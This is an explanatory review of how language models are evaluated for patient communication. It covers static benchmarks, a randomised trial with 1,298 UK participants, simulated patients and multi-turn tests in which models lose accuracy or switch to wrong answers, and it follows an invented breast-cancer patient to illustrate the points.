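# Longitudinal, multi-turn evaluation of language models for patient communication

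## What patient communication is and how language models are tested on it

Patient communication is the exchange of questions, explanations, bad news, comfort, advice and plans between people who are ill, or fear they may be, and the people who look after them. Many people now also have these conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and compose replies to what users type. Doctors use the same programs, but they can check a reply against their training. Patients seldom can, and Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* that this leaves them more exposed to harm from replies that are confident and wrong. Researchers have built many tests of how well the models handle medical questions, but most of the questions look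 little like a patient's conversation. Rajkomar and colleagues examined 18,707 questions from six public tests and found that 92% had no surrounding conversation.

Estimates of how many people ask chatbots about their health vary with the wording of the poll question. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), from KFF, a US health policy research organisation, reports that 32% of American adults had done so in the past year. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* gives the shares by topic as 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. West Health (2026), which polls jointly with Gallup, surveyed more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 and found that one in four, or over 66 million people, had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, so a good part of this use must be frequent. All these polls are American and rely on respondents'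 memory.

People use chatbots for health for several reasons. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), from Pew Research Center, is based on a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. A quarter of them use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Among people who use chatbots for any purpose, half have asked about the cause of symptoms. Usage records show a somewhat different pattern. Rajkomar and colleagues cite an analysis of over 500,000 health conversations on Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned the user's own symptoms or the management of a condition. Use peaked in the evening, when most clinics are closed.

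More than half of the users in the West Health poll turned to AI before or after seeing a doctor. Some people consult it repeatedly about the same treatment. The Associated Press (2026) interviewed Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Texas on weight-loss injections, who tells ChatGPT how she is feeling whenever she has a question about a symptom.

### What the conversation has to achieve

A test of communication needs an account of what communication is for. The one that fits best here comes from cancer care. In *Patient-Centered Communication in Cancer Care*, a monograph for the US National Cancer Institute, Epstein and Street (2007) divided communication into six functions, which the National Academies' *Delivering High-Quality Cancer Care* (2013) adopted for the whole course of treatment.

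*Building a relationship* means that patient and clinician trust each other and agree on who does what. Trust, in this account, is the patient's sense that the clinician will be there, is committed to her interests and is competent. *Exchanging information* runs in both directions, since the clinician also has to find out what the patient already believes. Epstein and Street give the example of a patient who thinks pain is an inevitable part of cancer and so may never mention a new pain, leaving a treatable recurrence unnoticed. *Responding to emotions* starts with noticing them. In the studies that the monograph reviews, physicians recognised fewer than a third of their distressed patients. After hasty reassurance, anxiety can drop at first and then rise above its original level.

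*Managing uncertainty* is a separate function because good information does not always remove doubt. A patient may have too little information, so much that she cannot choose between treatments, or a result that can be interpreted in more than one way, such as a tumour marker that has not changed. The clinician can then explain what is known and what is not, and help the patient live with the remaining uncertainty. *Making decisions* well requires that the choice reflect the patient's values and her understanding of the evidence. The clinician, the patient, or both together may make the final choice, and the part a patient wants to play can change between visits or even within one. *Enabling self-management* concerns what happens at home, and includes recommendations about what to do, instruction in how to do it, and help with obstacles such as a referral that never arrives.

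The six functions overlap. Epstein and Street give the example of a woman whose doctors advise her to take tamoxifen, which blocks the hormone oestrogen in breast tissue, for five years after breast cancer treatment. She will probably keep taking it only if she trusts her team, knows the side effects, can handle her fears, accepts that no treatment comes with a guarantee, had a say in the decision and remembers to take the tablets. A test that scores only one function will miss failures that start in another.

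The framework's developers had human clinicians in mind, and they acknowledged that research on uncertainty and self-management was sparse. It is still usable for chatbots because, as RTI International's *A Toolkit for Researchers and Practitioners* stresses, it focuses on the work that communication must do rather than on whether the clinician's style is friendly or supportive. A chatbot can easily produce a warm tone, so tone is weak evidence that it has done any of the six jobs.

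### One patient over two years

The balance among the functions changes over a disease trajectory, the course of an illness from first symptom through diagnosis and treatment to follow-up, recovery or death. Around diagnosis, a patient mostly needs information and help with fear. During treatment, she and her clinicians talk more about decisions and side effects. Later, her need for facts may shrink while uncertainty grows, because nobody can promise that the treatment worked. If the cancer cannot be cured, she faces harder decisions about which treatments to stop and where to be cared for. Relationship-building matters throughout, although she meets new clinicians at nearly every stage. After successful treatment she sees them less often, and Epstein and Street note that she may feel afraid and vulnerable long afterwards, while her family would rather talk about something else. A chatbot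 is an obvious place to take such worries because it is available at any hour.

Ruth, an invented patient, illustrates the changes. She is 52 and still has periods. Her age group, adults of 45 and over, accounts for the biggest recent increase in the use of AI for health information, according to *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. A biopsy shows that Ruth has early breast cancer of a type that grows in response to oestrogen. The tumour measures less than two centimetres and has not reached the lymph nodes. Surgeons remove the tumour but keep the breast. A test of gene activity in the tumour then shows a high risk that the cancer will return, so her oncologist recommends chemotherapy. Radiotherapy follows, then tamoxifen for at least five years, with a mammogram every year.

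Two details of Ruth's history matter later. She has taken the antidepressant paroxetine for years. It hinders the body from turning tamoxifen into its most active form, so doctors generally look for a different antidepressant before a woman starts tamoxifen. Ruth also does not want to hear survival figures at the time of the biopsy.

| When | What has happened | What Ruth asks the chatbot | What weighs most |
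|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | The biopsy report appears online before her appointment | What do these words mean? She mentions paroxetine and wants no survival figures | Information, emotions |
| Week 3 | Her surgeon offers removal of the tumour with radiotherapy, or removal of the breast | How do the two compare? | Decisions |
| Month 3 | She has started chemotherapy | Her temperature is 38.4 °C; can it wait until morning? | Self-management |
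| Month 9 | She has started tamoxifen | Hot flushes keep her awake; may she stop the tablets? | Self-management, decisions |
| Year 2 | Her mammogram is clear, but her back hurts | Has the cancer come back, and how likely is that? | Uncertainty, emotions |

The right answer to the same question can change over time. In month 3, a temperature of 38.4 °C requires medical care that night, because chemotherapy lowers the number of white blood cells that fight infection. In year 2, the same reading would usually mean an ordinary infection. Ruth's preferences have also changed by then. She earlier wanted to avoid figures, but now she asks for one.

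### Long conversations and repeated ones

A *turn* is one message from the patient and the model's reply. A *session* is one continuous conversation, and a patient who comes back later starts a new one. *Multi-turn evaluation* scores a model over several turns of one session. *Longitudinal evaluation* follows the same patient, real or simulated, over several sessions separated in time.

If Ruth types forty messages on the evening of the biopsy report, a test of that conversation is multi-turn but not longitudinal. If she asks one question on each of the five dates in the table, a test of all five conversations is longitudinal, even though each has only one turn. The two kinds of test put different demands on a model. Within a session, the chatbot normally sends the earlier messages to the model along with each new one, so the model still has the word "paroxetine" when Ruth asks her next question,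 unless the conversation has outgrown the amount of text the model can take in. In a new session, the model has that fact only if the chatbot has stored it or Ruth repeats it, and she has little reason to repeat it because nobody has told her that the two drugs interact. Stored facts also go out of date, as her wish about survival figures did.

Some communication failures are visible only across visits. In their monograph, Epstein and Street describe a 48-year-old factory worker, based on a real patient with details altered. After her operation for breast cancer, the surgeon told her that he "got it all". This was a fair summary of a clean result, but it left her puzzled when the hospital sent her to an oncologist about chemotherapy, which nobody had mentioned. The oncologist explained the benefits and risks, said that research into the best option was still going on, and gave her a booklet.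 The list of side effects frightened her, and the word "experimental" made her think she would be a guinea pig. She never made the follow-up appointment. Epstein and Street estimate that going without chemotherapy raised her absolute risk of recurrence by 5 to 10 percentage points. A grader who assessed the surgeon's remark and the oncologist's explanation separately might well have passed both.

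### Four kinds of test

*Exam questions* are the simplest kind of test. In a static question-answer benchmark, the model answers each of a fixed set of questions once, and a program or a person compares the answer with a reference. A typical item would be "Which antidepressant reduces the effect of tamoxifen?", which a model could answer correctly without finding out that Ruth takes paroxetine. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models*, reviewed research on language models in health care communication and left out studies that only measured accuracy on such questions. They reasoned that such accuracy reflects how well a model retrieves knowledge and does not show how it responds to a patient's feedback or emotional needs.

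*Rubric-scored replies* allow for questions with more than one good answer. A rubric is a written list of criteria, for example that the reply to Ruth's message in month 3 tells her to seek care at once and explains why. A doctor or an automated grader (a second language model given the same rubric) checks the reply against the list. HealthBench, the best-known set of this kind, contains 5,000 conversations. These tests usually score one reply to a prewritten conversation, so the tested model has had no influence on what the patient said before it.

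The tested model does influence the conversation when it talks to a *simulated patient*, which is a language model instructed to play the patient in a case the researcher has written. The script for a simulated Ruth might include the paroxetine, along with an instruction to mention it only if asked. Medical schools have long used people, called patient actors, for the same purpose. A simulation costs little, can run thousands of times, and can move from week 1 to year 2 in seconds. However, a language model may not behave enough like a frightened 52-year-old woman for the test to be realistic.

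*Studies with people* range from those in which volunteers act out a written scenario to those in which patients use a chatbot during their own treatment. The strongest design is the randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns people to use the chatbot or do without it and compares their outcomes. These studies are slow and expensive, and following one patient through a case as long as Ruth's would take two years. They are also the only way to establish the predictive validity of the cheaper tests, which is how well a test score predicts results with real patients.

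Research leans towards evaluations that take fewer resources. Chang and colleagues found 96 studies that met their criteria, all from 2023 to 2025, and did not grade them for quality. The number that dealt with live interaction grew from none in 2023 to 6 in 2024 and 32 in 2025. Five of the 96 were randomised controlled trials.

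## What a score on single questions shows about helping patients

Language models now do very well on medical exam questions. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a comparison in *Nature Medicine* in which Google's Gemini answered 97.4% of a set of US licensing-exam questions correctly. Gemini, GPT and Claude all scored higher than two products made for doctors, OpenEvidence (89.6%) and UpToDate (88.4%). A human candidate needs roughly 60% to pass.

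It is tempting to conclude from such numbers that the model would help a patient who consulted it. Perhaps it would, but the conclusion rests on three premises that the score does not supply:

1. The questions in the test resemble what patients bring to a chatbot.
2. A model that can handle a complete, tidy case can also handle a patient's partial account of it.
3. When the model gives correct advice, the patient takes it up.

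Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a systematic review of 445 benchmarks, which found that researchers routinely measure a capability through tasks that do not represent it.

### Whether the questions resemble what patients bring

Rajkomar and colleagues examined 18,707 questions from six public sets. Two contain short search-engine queries, with a median length of seven or eight words. A third contains medical forum posts of about 150 words in which people describe their case to physicians. Two more contain prompts about sleep and fitness built from wearable-tracker data, and the sixth is HealthBench. The researchers, all Apple employees, labeled each question by features such as topic, risk and purpose, using a simple rule-based program for the tracker prompts and OpenAI's GPT-5.2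 for the rest. A second model agreed with 90% of the labels on HealthBench, and two physicians who checked a sample of 80 questions judged 97% of the labels reasonable.

Overall, 91.9% of the questions are single-turn. Of the 1,508 questions that include earlier conversation, 1,499 come from HealthBench and nine from the forum posts. A developer who tests without HealthBench is therefore testing almost entirely on first messages.

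The mix of subjects also differs from what doctors see. Managing a chronic illness accounts for 5.5% of the questions but 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Prevention accounts for 2.7% of the questions and 23% of the visits. Only new symptoms have about the same share of both, at 24%. Few of the questions resemble Ruth's. Breast cancer comes up in 103 of the 18,707, and only six of those are part of a multi-turn conversation. Questions about drug interactions, such as the one between her paroxetine and tamoxifen, make up 0.8%. Text copied from a medical record, such as her biopsy report, appears in 0.6%.

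Office visits are an imperfect basis for comparison, as Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge. Someone with high blood pressure may see a doctor to renew a prescription and ask a chatbot about something else. The tracker prompts also inflate the total, because their developers expanded 857 cases into 3,271 prompts, all of them single-turn. Leaving them out raises the multi-turn share from 8.1% to 9.8% and the chronic-illness share from 5.5% to 6.7%, so both remain small. More importantly, the researchers did not run any model on the missing kinds of question. Models may handle chronic illness well, but the benchmarks provide hardly any evidence either way.

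HealthBench comes closest to a patient's conversation. Of its 5,000 conversations, each with a physician-written rubric, Rajkomar and colleagues kept the 3,692 that did not come from health professionals, and 40.6% of these run over several turns. About one in ten is about where or how soon to seek care, and 8% are about managing an existing condition. However, *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a competing test from Amazon, classes HealthBench as fixed and non-interactive. A grader can credit the model for asking a good question, but the model gets no answer, so the test cannot show how the model would have used one.

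Vatanparvar and colleagues also report that only 14% of HealthBench's criteria apply to more than one conversation. A physician writing criteria for one case can require exactly what that patient needs, but anyone who adds a new case has to write its criteria from scratch.

Even moving from exam questions to conversations changes the ranking of models. In the comparison EMARKETER describes, Gemini led on the exam, but GPT scored highest on a set of open-ended medical conversations, with 88.0% to Gemini's 79.3% and Claude's 77.0%.

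### A trial with 1,298 people

Evidence on the other two premises has to involve people who are not doctors. The fullest evidence comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

Three doctors drafted ten scenarios about situations that arise at home, from a common cold and hay fever to gallstones, pneumonia and a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is a bleed around the brain. They revised the texts until they agreed on the right response to each. The options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions each scenario could plausibly indicate. Every text also included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so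 a reader had to work out what mattered.

Between August and October 2024, the team recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which can search the web. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios. For each, they chose a level of care and named the conditions that influenced their choice. The team collected 600 responses from each group.

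For comparison, the researchers gave each model the full text of the scenarios 600 times and asked it the same two questions. The table shows those results next to the results with people.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
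| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

Averaged over the three models, the share of correct conditions was 94.9% for the model alone and under 34.5% for people using it. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The researchers found no significant difference between any chatbot group and the control group in choosing the right level of care. Across all four groups, 43.0% of these choices were correct, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

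The result for the level of care is less dramatic than the one for conditions, but it matters more for safety. On their own, the models chose the correct level of care only 56.3% of the time, so part of the users' poor performance comes from the models. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and its users was not statistically significant. Even without users involved, the models named diseases almost perfectly but were mediocre at judging what to do about them.

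### What patients leave out

Information was first lost when participants described their symptoms, before the chatbots had given any advice. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the whole text, but in only about 69% of their conversations with people. To see why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts by hand, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the relevant information. Seven of those 16 participants added symptoms later, either because the model asked or of their own accord. One participant with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

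Exam questions leave out the work of finding the relevant facts, because the question writer has already chosen them. In medical practice, that work is a large part of the job. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors had reached the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history.

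Two participants with the brain-bleed scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages and received opposite advice. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints both replies. One suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room with an over-the-counter painkiller, while the other told the user to go to the emergency room. Bean commented that "very, very small words make very big differences".

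Bean and colleagues treat the pair as a case of inconsistency, but the messages differed in a way a doctor would notice. Both participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light, but only the second wrote that the headache had come on suddenly, the feature that most strongly suggests a bleed. The first participant left this out, presumably without knowing how important it was, and GPT-4o did not ask. Its advice to that participant was also wrong on the facts it did have, since a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light needs urgent assessment however it began.

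The models made mistakes of their own in the conversations. Two focused on a single term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia", and wrote about little else. Another recommended that a participant in the United Kingdom call a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line.

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested whether models newer than GPT-4o are better at drawing out the missing facts, using versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude chosen to approximate the consumer chatbots. They wrote four cases that open with a vague message and become more alarming as the patient says more. One begins "leg sore maybe pulled it." Later messages reveal a swollen calf after a long journey and hormonal contraception, which together suggest a blood clot. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave self-care advice before the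 patient had answered any questions. In a case that opens with vomiting and a guess at food poisoning, none of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medicines, though the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection. The exception was the message "chest hurt", to which all three responded with emergency warnings and questions.

The researchers then added a short general instruction to ask about urgency before advising. The number of combinations in which advice came first dropped from nine to zero, and the number with a summary the patient could read to a clinician rose from zero to ten. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medicines in its first reply, so the instruction changed the order of the conversation more reliably than its content.

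This is a small demonstration with one run per combination, and the researchers wrote the cases to bring out the problem. Early advice is not always harmful, and even without the instruction the models corrected 8 of 9 dangerous plans, such as sleeping off the symptoms, once the patient mentioned them. Still, the conversations show that 2026 models can respond to a partial account as if it were the whole case.

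### What people do with a correct answer

In the trial, more correct answers were lost because participants left out a condition the model had suggested than because the model never suggested one. The model mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of the final answers included one. Participants therefore left out roughly half of the correct suggestions they were shown.

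Part of the explanation is that the chatbots rarely gave the right answer alone. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at choosing from the chatbots' suggestions. This is not surprising, because people who could tell a gallstone from a stomach ulcer would have less need to ask a chatbot.

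Multiple-choice exam scores don't show whether a model would leave a patient to choose between several possible answers, because the exam makes it commit to one. In a conversation, the model can mention three possibilities, one of them right, and leave the choice to the patient, who is the person least able to make it.

The transcripts also show people using the chatbots in ways that exams don't reproduce. Several asked mainly yes-or-no questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress, which limited what the model could usefully say. Two seem to have judged the advice as they would a person's, and one of them remarked that the AI "seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld information and later used it to check the model's suggestions. Some did well, including a participant with the kidney-stone scenario who corrected Llama 3 after it misread the symptoms.

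The trial may in some respects overstate how badly people use a model's advice. The scoring rewards people for naming a condition, but a person who hurries to hospital without remembering the words "subarachnoid haemorrhage" has still benefited. The participants were also healthy, earned £2.25 for taking part and worked from a written description. A patient in real pain has a stronger motive to read the reply carefully and can check her own body for details the text lacks. But she may also be frightened, exhausted or inclined to believe the more comforting of two explanations. Bean and colleagues chose written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and acknowledge that these leave out urgency and stress.

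A separate trial in Germany, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found a similar result when people decided where to seek care before and after using a tool. Those who used a high-performing symptom-checker app improved from 53.2% to 64.5% correct, while those who used a language model stayed at about 55%. Such an app asks the user a series of questions and ends with a recommendation, so it leaves less to the user at both points where the chatbots failed.

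### Whether cheaper tests would have predicted the result

Bean and colleagues checked whether a benchmark could have predicted these failures. From MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing-exam questions, they selected 236 items about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with the results of the people who had used it. The model's exam score was higher than its users' score for choosing the level of care in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their score for identifying conditions in all 30. The exam scores and user scores were largely uncorrelated. In several combinations, the model scored above 80% on the exam items while its users scored below 20%.

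Noise could easily have hidden a weak correlation, because there are only thirty data points and some are based on very few exam items, such as the six on tinnitus and the ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage. But a strong correlation would probably have shown, and a developer would need a strong one to use the exam score as a forecast.

The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients. They instructed GPT-4o to play someone without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three chatbots, in 300 conversations overall. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their choices were also unnaturally uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care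 or none did.

To see whether the simulation at least identified the harder scenarios, the team fitted a line predicting real users' scores from simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on a scenario, real users did too. For the level of care, the three models' slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20, and only GPT-4o's was clearly different from zero. For naming conditions, all three were at or slightly below zero. In this case, adding turns to the test did not make it a good predictor, because the simulated patients did not make the same mistakes as real users.

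### What the scores are still good for

Exam scores are still useful despite these findings, because a model needs medical knowledge to help patients. If a model does not know that paroxetine interferes with tamoxifen, it cannot warn Ruth, however skilfully it asks about her medicines. A low score is therefore a good reason to keep a model away from patients, though a high score does not show that it would help them. Exams become less useful as scores rise, and they do little to separate the leading general-purpose models, which all score above 89%.

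Knowledge tests also remain informative in areas where models are still weak, and judging the level of care seems to be one of them. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found that language models working alone chose correctly in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases, compared with 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. The ranges overlap, so a patient could not count on a model to improve her decision even if communication were perfect.

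The other arguments for fixed tests are that they are quick to run and make models easy to compare. A laboratory can put the same questions to a new model on the day of its release and compare the result with every earlier model. Bean and colleagues needed eight weeks to collect their responses, and their paper appeared almost 16 months after the last participant had finished, which is too slow to repeat for every update. But a question that has been public for years may have been in a model's training data, as Vatanparvar and colleagues point out, and this makes scores hard to compare. Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios for that reason. Comparing models also doesn't require single questions, since Vatanparvar and colleagues ran ten models through the same 1,200 simulated scenarios.

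A fixed test can overstate or understate how well a model does in more realistic use, so a reader cannot correct the score by a set amount. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 written cases in 16 variations each. The service directed 52% of the emergencies to less urgent care than they needed, although it recognised classic ones such as stroke. In response, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports a partial replication on 17 scenarios with five models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers replaced the exam-style prompt with messages phrased as a patient might write them, the models' overall score rose from 63.6% to 70.1%. The exam format understated how well these models did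 in a more natural exchange, whereas in the trial by Bean and colleagues models did far better on the full written case than they did with people.

### Trials with newer models

The most common objection to the trial is that its models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound and expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people using those models would do better too. Members of the team write in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that triage studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

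That answer is only partly convincing. The test of ChatGPT Health and the small study by Hua and colleagues show newer models misjudging urgency and advising too early, but neither had human users, so they can't show whether people now take up correct advice more often. The simulated conversations of Vatanparvar and colleagues also give evidence of progress, with triage pass rates ranging from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. Settling the matter would take a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and none has appeared.

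The closest thing to a repeat of the British trial is a larger trial in China. According to the registry record that Syfrah (2025) reproduces, it aimed to enrol 6,360 adults and assigned participants to use either the DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine on one of 48 short cases. Participants named possible causes and a level of care before and after using the tool, so the researchers can see whether it improved or worsened their answers. The researchers also tested four models and 33 physicians on the same cases. The trial finished in July 2025, but the record, last updated that November, contains no results. The trial's models are newer than those in the British trial but still predate 2026.

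*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (October 2026) tested a recent system with people. The experiment, offered to 5,960 American adults in the Google Health App, compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an agent designed to help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to each person's circumstances, and about equally safe. People who used the agents also more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. But no group went without a chatbot, and participants answered the survey immediately after the conversation, too early to show whether they went on to make better decisions.

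## How answers change over the turns of a conversation

Trials with people give the best evidence of what happens when a patient consults a chatbot, but no laboratory can run one for every new model. A cheaper way to get closer to a real exchange is to spread a question with a known answer over several turns. The answer key stays the same, so any change in the score must come from the conversation. Researchers have given the model the facts one at a time, proposed a series of wrong answers, and challenged an answer the model had already given. Scores fell on average in every case, but the drops range from under one percentage point to nearly eighty, and researchers disagree about the cause.

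### Giving the facts one at a time

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split ordinary test questions into pieces. In one school arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. The first message of the split version asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages supply the rate, the target and the melting, with at most one piece per message. A language model plays the user and picks the piece that best fits what the tested model has just written. The tested model can attempt a solution at any turn, and the conversation ends when an attempt is right or the pieces run out.

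The experiment tested 15 models on 600 non-medical tasks of six kinds: computer code, database queries, commands to other software, arithmetic, captions for tables and summaries of documents. Each model attempted each task ten times per format. Scores averaged 39% lower when the facts came in pieces over several turns than when one message gave the whole task. Splitting a task also rewords it, so Laban and Hayashi ran a control that gave the model all the pieces at once, as a list. Scores then stayed at 95% of the single-message level, so the turns caused most of the loss and the wording very little. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting a task in two was enough to lower scores.

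Most of the loss came from lower reliability. Models' best performance, measured by the 90th-percentile run, fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. A model could solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next, even though it had every fact by the end of each run.

In another variant, the user ended the piecemeal conversation with a message repeating all the pieces, which separates the effect of missing facts from the effect of the earlier chat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it saw the list of pieces at the start, 59.1 when it got them one by one, and 76.6 after the final repetition. Since the last message contained all the information the model needed, the earlier exchange accounts for the remaining gap of about 14 points. According to Laban and Hayashi, the models propose complete solutions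 too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own wrong attempts. They also write long replies, in which their guesses become hard to tell apart from what the user told them.

Suppose that during her fever in month 3, Ruth first writes that her temperature is 38.4 °C and asks whether it can wait until morning, then mentions her chemotherapy two messages later. A model that has already advised rest and fluids now has to drop that advice entirely, because adding a line about chemotherapy to it would still leave her at home.

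The simulated users were more helpful than patients because they were willing to reveal every piece of information, which participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues often never did. But the test is also harder than a real conversation, because few people give only one fact per message.

### Proposing other answers

Patients offer possible explanations as well as facts. When Ruth's back hurts in year 2, she might ask whether the cancer has spread, then whether it could be her kidneys, then whether she has a slipped disc. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on this pattern, called "stick-or-switch". The test starts with a multiple-choice question cut down to two options, a target answer and one wrong answer. If the model picks the target, the next message offers another wrong answer and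 asks whether to stick or switch. This continues until the model switches or the wrong answers run out.

The score is the share of questions on which the model still holds the target answer at turn *T*:

$$C_T = \frac{\sum_{i} h_{i,1} \times h_{i,2} \times \cdots \times h_{i,T}}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of questions, and for question *i* at turn *t*, *h* is 1 if the model chose the target answer and 0 if it did not. Because the formula multiplies these values across turns, a question's score stays at zero once the model fails to choose the target answer. If a model has a 90% chance of keeping the target answer at each turn, then out of 100 questions it will, on average, still have kept it on 90 after the first turn, 81 after the second, 73 after the third and 66 after the fourth. But a model that always ranked the right answer above every alternative would never switch, and its final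 score would be at least as high as its score on the ordinary question.

Guo and colleagues tested 17 models on three sets of questions: MedQA, Indian medical entrance exams, and difficult cases from the dermatology, ophthalmology and psychiatry journals of the American Medical Association. In one version of the test, the target was the correct answer. In the other, they removed that answer and made "none of the above" the target, so the model had to keep abstaining while the user offered one wrong answer after another. The table shows the results for some of the models, in percent.

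| Model and questions | Picks the right answer, all options shown at once | Still holds the right answer at the end | Still holds "none of the above" at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, MedQA | 90.5 | 89.8 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5.2, journal cases | 78.5 | 76.2 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o, MedQA | 85.5 | 80.0 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o, journal cases | 69.2 | 52.5 | 19.2 |
| Average of 17 models, MedQA | 57.4 | 41.0 | 25.0 |

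GPT-5.2 lost only 0.8 points on MedQA and 2.3 on the journal cases when it defended a correct answer, but a reported 21.0 and 29.5 points when it defended an abstention. The exact size of the abstention losses is doubtful because, in the published tables, the starting figures for abstention match the ordinary exam scores to the decimal for all 17 models. They therefore seem to be exam scores, not the share of questions on which a model chose "none of the above" when it saw all the options together. The final percentages do not depend on these starting figures.

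The final percentages also combine two kinds of failure, since a model can fail to abstain at the first turn or abstain and then give way under pressure. In a separate two-turn test on MedQA, GPT-5.2 gave up an abstention for a second wrong answer only 4.2% of the time. If it gave way at that rate in each of three later turns, it would keep about 88% of its initial abstentions. To finish at 69.5%, it would have had to abstain on about 79% of the questions at first. By this rough estimate, GPT-5.2 lost more MedQA questions by choosing wrongly at the start than by yielding later. On the journal cases, it gave way 20.1% of the time and lost at least as many questions by yielding as by choosing wrongly at the start.

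The two-turn test also measured whether a model switches for good reasons. After an abstention, the next message offered either the correct answer or another wrong one. In the paper's tables, only a minority of the 17 models adopted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, although Guo and colleagues conclude that many models switch "blindly" in this way. On MedQA, GPT-5.2 accepted 93.1% of the right suggestions and 4.2% of the wrong ones, and GPT-4o accepted 92.0% and 15.4%. On the journal cases, GPT-4o accepted 94.4% of the right suggestions and 53.0% of the wrong ones.

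The clearest blind switchers are three models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, which accepted both kinds of suggestion about half the time. Their other results also look close to chance. A model that chose by coin flip at every turn would keep the target answer 12.5% of the time over three turns and 6.3% over four. These models finished at about 13% on two of the question sets and at about 6% on MedQA, whose original version has five options and so allows four turns. Yet they answered 58% to 70% of ordinary MedQA questions correctly. The test required an immediate answer without written reasoning, and the near-chance results suggest that the models struggled with that format rather than deferred to the user. Without these three models, the average loss on MedQA when defending a correct answer falls from 16.4 points to about 7.6.

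### Challenging an answer already given

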